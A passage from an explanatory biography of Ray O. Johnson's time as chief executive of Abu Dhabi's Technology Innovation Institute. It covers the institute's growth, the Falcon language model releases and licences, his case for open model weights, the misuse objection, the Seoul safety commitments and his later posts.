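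Al Bannai did not mention any of this when he explained the choice. He said ATRC had wanted an excellent specialist in research and technology who also came from industry and could get results from the institute's projects. He expected Johnson to enlarge the research team, see that current work met its objectives, and use his contacts to make TII better known and open new markets.

Johnson's stated aims were similar but less detailed. He wanted to work with the researchers to achieve competitive results and help "breakthrough solutions" reach the market. He said he had followed the institute's announcements since its start, but neither he nor TII explained how it came to hire him.

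In its announcement, TII generously credited him with "over four decades of experience in global technology leadership". Those four decades would have to begin before August 1981, about three years before he finished his first degree. TII also mentioned business strategies that had produced several new billion-dollar lines of business, without naming any.

### Did he leave Bessemer?

TII wrote that Johnson "was" an operating partner at Bessemer Venture Partners before he joined the institute, which suggests that he had left. But Rigetti's 2024 proxy statement lists both jobs as current, as does *Dr. Ray O. Johnson*, an undated page by a technology diplomacy organisation that he advised. Rigetti's 2025 and 2026 statements list him at Bessemer continuously since 2015. Bessemer itself gives 2015 as the year he joined and mentions no departure.

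The proxy statements are probably better evidence of his title, because a listed company is legally responsible for what it tells shareholders about its directors. TII may have used the past tense loosely, or Johnson may have kept the title while doing little or no work for the firm. None of these accounts shows how much time he spent working for Bessemer while running the institute.

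## What did he do and say as the institute's chief executive, and how did the job end?

Johnson ran TII for two years and nine months. Its staff roughly tripled in that time, and its AI centre released the first Falcon models. He often spoke for the institute, but it answered to ATRC, and it is hard to tell which of its decisions were his.

### How the institute grew

TII had seven research centres and more than 375 researchers, scientists and engineers when Johnson arrived. A biography for the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference where he spoke in December 2022, lists 570 staff. TII's biography of him, *Dr. Ray O. Johnson*, listed 1,153 in about April 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute (2024) counted ten centres and "over 1,100 scientists and researchers" when it named his successor that May.

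That last figure probably covers the whole staff, because it nearly matches the 1,153 "team members" in the biography, some of whom must have been administrators. The 2021 figure was described only as research and engineering jobs, and if TII left support staff out of it, the institute grew somewhat less than threefold. Most of the growth came after the end of 2022.

TII added four centres, for AI and digital science, biotechnology, renewable and sustainable energy, and propulsion and space. Digital security disappeared from the list of centres, so the total rose by three. It is unclear whether the digital security centre closed, merged with another or changed its name.

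Johnson wanted to employ more Emiratis while keeping the institute international. TII employed about 100 Emiratis in October 2021, 140 according to the December 2022 biography and 252 according to the 2024 one. Their share of the staff fell from 25 to 22 per cent between the two biographies because TII hired foreigners even faster.

The same two biographies show research output growing faster than staff. Publications rose from "more than 200" to 1,179, and patents from just over 10 to 53. These totals don't measure quality, and the earlier ones may have been out of date when the conference used them.

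Some of the achievements in these biographies should be read with caution. The 2022 version describes Noor, which TII launched that year, as the world's largest Arabic language model to date. The 2024 version calls it the world's first, which is wrong, since researchers in Beirut had released an Arabic model called AraBERT in 2020. Warner (2021), in *Abu Dhabi to open AI research centre to drive high-tech innovation*, reported that TII already had the Middle East's first quantum computer, with photographs of the refrigerator that cools its chip. But more than two years later, TII's biography credited Johnson only with "starting work" on building one.

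Johnson said on his appointment that he wanted to bring inventions to market, but there is less evidence about sales. He told Warner that autonomous robots would probably be among TII's first products and that quantum research would take longer. He called this a "portfolio approach", in which some projects are always close to reaching customers. One robot in development was a boat that would sail itself to an oil spill and send out robotic fish to assess the damage. The biographies list laboratories, software libraries and papers, but no product sales or revenue.

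### ASPIRE

Johnson also became chief executive of ASPIRE, ATRC's arm for programme management and business development. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council appoints CEO to lead ASPIRE* names Arthur Morrish, a former executive at the arms maker Raytheon, as ASPIRE's first chief executive.

Johnson probably took over in spring 2022. On 30 March that year, the World Government Summit in Dubai listed him only as chief executive of TII, while the Delphi Economic Forum, held in Greece in April, gave him both titles. These listings are weak evidence for an exact date, since organisers often shorten biographies or use old ones. He certainly held both posts by the end of the year, when the Abu Dhabi Space Debate listed him as head of both organisations. By then the GFCC, an international federation of competitiveness councils, had also appointed him to its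 board.

It is not clear when he left ASPIRE. TII's 2024 biography doesn't mention his post there, so he may have given it up before he left the institute.

### Johnson's part in the decisions

In October 2021, two months after he arrived, Johnson told Warner about plans for an AI research centre with a staff of 50 by the following year. The centre was to help the other seven laboratories with data and algorithms, for example for robots. Warner does not mention language models, which ChatGPT made famous more than a year later. The plan may have predated Johnson.

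The AI and Digital Science Research Centre led the work on Falcon, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B"* (2023). Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Centre Unit, spoke for the project alongside Johnson and ATRC's Faisal Al Bannai. None of the announcements credits Johnson with deciding to train or publish the models. As chief executive he presumably approved the work and found people and money for it, but the record doesn't show how much he shaped it.

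ATRC's role is clearer in the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit set up to support open-source AI. CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024) reports that TII committed $300 million as a founding member. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, however, reports that ATRC formed the foundation, Al Bannai announced it and the Abu Dhabi government is providing the money. The accounts are compatible because the government owns both ATRC and TII, but they suggest that the decision came from above Johnson. Neither states over what period the money would be spent.

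### The Falcon releases

Falcon is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. TII called Falcon "open source" because anyone could download the weights. It first presented Falcon in March 2023 and published the weights in May.

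| Date | Release | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion | TII's own, modelled on the open-source licence Apache 2.0 |
| 31 May 2023 | Falcon 40B, new terms | 40 billion | Apache 2.0, without royalties |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | TII's own; allows commercial use, but limits offering the model as a hosted service |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | TII's own, with a policy on acceptable use |

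TII trained Falcon 40B on a trillion tokens. It put the computing required at 75 per cent of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a model from 2020. A common estimate gives almost the same answer:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For Falcon 40B this comes to 2.4 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.15 × 10²³, so the ratio is 76 per cent. TII's figure is therefore plausible, but it compares the cost of training and not the quality of the models.

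TII cited a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as evidence of Falcon 40B's quality. The model ranked first there when TII dropped the royalties, according to TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023). The leaderboard covered only models with downloadable weights, so it left out OpenAI's GPT-4. Johnson exaggerated later that year when he called Falcon 180B "the world's most powerful AI model" in *Science, Research and Deep Tech are Leading the Wave of Innovation*, an interview in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

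Falcon did not keep its lead. In 2026 its strengths are narrower, mainly in Arabic, where Falcon-H1 Arabic led a specialist leaderboard early in the year, and in compact models that need little memory and energy, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*.

### His case for open AI

Johnson gave his fullest argument about AI shortly after the first release, in *Innovating toward a responsible AI future*, an essay on The Times of Israel's website from about June 2023. He wrote that the dystopias of 1980s science fiction still seemed "far-fetched" because modern governments were taking a responsible attitude. His main example was Israel, which had published principles for responsible AI research and set up working groups to prepare a national policy.

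This argument is weak because principles and working groups show only that a government is paying attention, not that it can prevent harm, and Johnson named no law or means of enforcement. He also assumed that governments themselves would use AI well. He had sounded less sure in 2021, when he told Warner that some countries were developing robotic capabilities "that need to be watched".

He then argued that publishing Falcon would spread its benefits and make AI more transparent. The passage repeats two sentences of TII's royalty announcement almost word for word, so it is better evidence of the institute's position than of Johnson's own thinking. In the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East interview, he similarly said that open release encouraged accountability and let people around the world help improve the models.

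The point about benefits is strong, because a company or university that has the weights can adapt a model to its own needs without asking the developer. It can also run the model on its own computers. Middle East AI News points out that this appeals to governments and companies that do not want to send confidential data to a foreign supplier. Johnson cared about this kind of independence before Falcon existed. He told Warner that the pandemic had reminded countries of the risk of depending on others, though he also wanted TII to export its technology.

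Model weights are of limited use to people who cannot afford to run them. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Falcon 40B fills about 80 gigabytes of memory and Falcon 180B about 360, far more than most personal computers have. Compression reduces this but loses some accuracy, while further training needs more memory. When TII released Falcon 40B, it also invited proposals for projects and offered computing power for the best ones, with help from VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm. Johnson called computing power "the new fuel that drives technological innovation". The offer made the model's openness more useful to the winners, but TII and ATRC decided who won.

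His claim about transparency is only partly right. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as often as they like and examine its internal workings, but they cannot fully check how TII made it without the training data and code. TII published part of RefinedWeb, the web text that supplied most of the early models' training data. In September 2025 the OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an assessment of the later Falcon-H1, found the weights available but only a small sample of the data and no training code, and judged that the licence was not open. By that standard, Falcon 40B's Apache 2.0 licence was more open than Falcon-H1's.

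### The problem of misuse

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer. The user can retrain that copy to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a serious danger, it cannot make anyone delete the model or install a safer version. TII's later acceptable use policy gave it legal grounds to act against people who misused its models, but only if it could identify them.

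Johnson did not answer this objection in the essay, the interview or his statements at the releases. He came closest in the interview, when he said that everyone involved in AI must use it responsibly and that open release invited the world to build ethics into Falcon's development. Open release may attract well-meaning researchers who find and fix faults, but it does not stop people who want to do harm, because they can keep using the old version. He may have said more elsewhere. The World Governments Summit's page *Dr. Ray O. Johnson* lists him for a roundtable on responsible AI on 14 February 2024, the day after the report of the Falcon Foundation's launch.

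A better defence of releasing Falcon 40B was that comparable weights from Meta were already circulating, so keeping Falcon private would have denied a criminal very little. This defence is less convincing for Falcon 180B, which went straight to the top of the leaderboard and was much larger than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It would fail for any model that gave users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, so a developer who relies on it has to test each model before release.

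### The succession and the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 TII announced that Najwa Aaraj, previously chief researcher at its cryptography and autonomous robotics centres, had succeeded Johnson. Al Bannai thanked Johnson for his "invaluable contributions", and TII credited him with laying the institute's foundations. Neither gave a reason for the change or mentioned a next post for him.

Al Bannai said the institute needed a leader with a distinguished record in research. In 2021 he had wanted someone from industry as well. This difference is weak evidence of why Johnson left. It could reflect a change in priorities, but officials usually describe a job in terms that suit the person they have just appointed.

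Also on 21 May, TII was one of 16 organisations that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's statement *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The statement quotes Aaraj as chief executive and does not mention Johnson. TII's announcement of the succession does not mention Seoul.

The commitments are voluntary. According to an unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation must assess the risks of its most advanced models before release, including foreseeable misuse, and define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If it cannot keep the risk below that point, it must not develop or release the model. It also had to publish a safety framework explaining its approach by the next summit, held in Paris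 in February 2025.

Such a framework would have been an obvious place for TII to explain how it decides whether a model is safe to publish. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that also signed, released its framework days before the Paris summit. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, still had TII among six signatories without a published framework.

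TII signed the commitments knowing that a framework was due. It could argue that it has nothing to report, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and its recent models are small, but it could have made that argument in a short document. Johnson left nine months before the deadline, so he was not responsible for missing it.

At least one later article, Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, still calls him TII's chief executive and quotes him on AI that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The article is undated but apparently appeared well after May 2024. TII's own announcement is the better source, so the magazine probably used an old statement or an outdated title.

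### Later posts

Johnson has since joined the board of TurbineOne, a San Francisco company whose software helps soldiers analyse information. Edwards's *Ray Johnson Named TurbineOne Board Director* gives no date but describes TII as a former employer. In his statement, Johnson said that fast decision support "at the edge" was vital to winning conflicts. That means running the software on equipment close to the fighting, so that troops don't rely on a connection to a distant data centre.

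His connection with Red Cell Partners, an American firm that founds and funds technology companies, is less certain. The firm's team page *Ray O. Johnson, PhD* is on what looks like a test copy of its website. The page gives his title at Bessemer but no role at Red Cell, so he may be an adviser.

Johnson is also said to be senior adviser to the president of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, but the claim is unsourced. The Red Cell page and a biography by Boom Supersonic, both written after he left TII, do not mention the role. He remains at Bessemer and on Rigetti's board.
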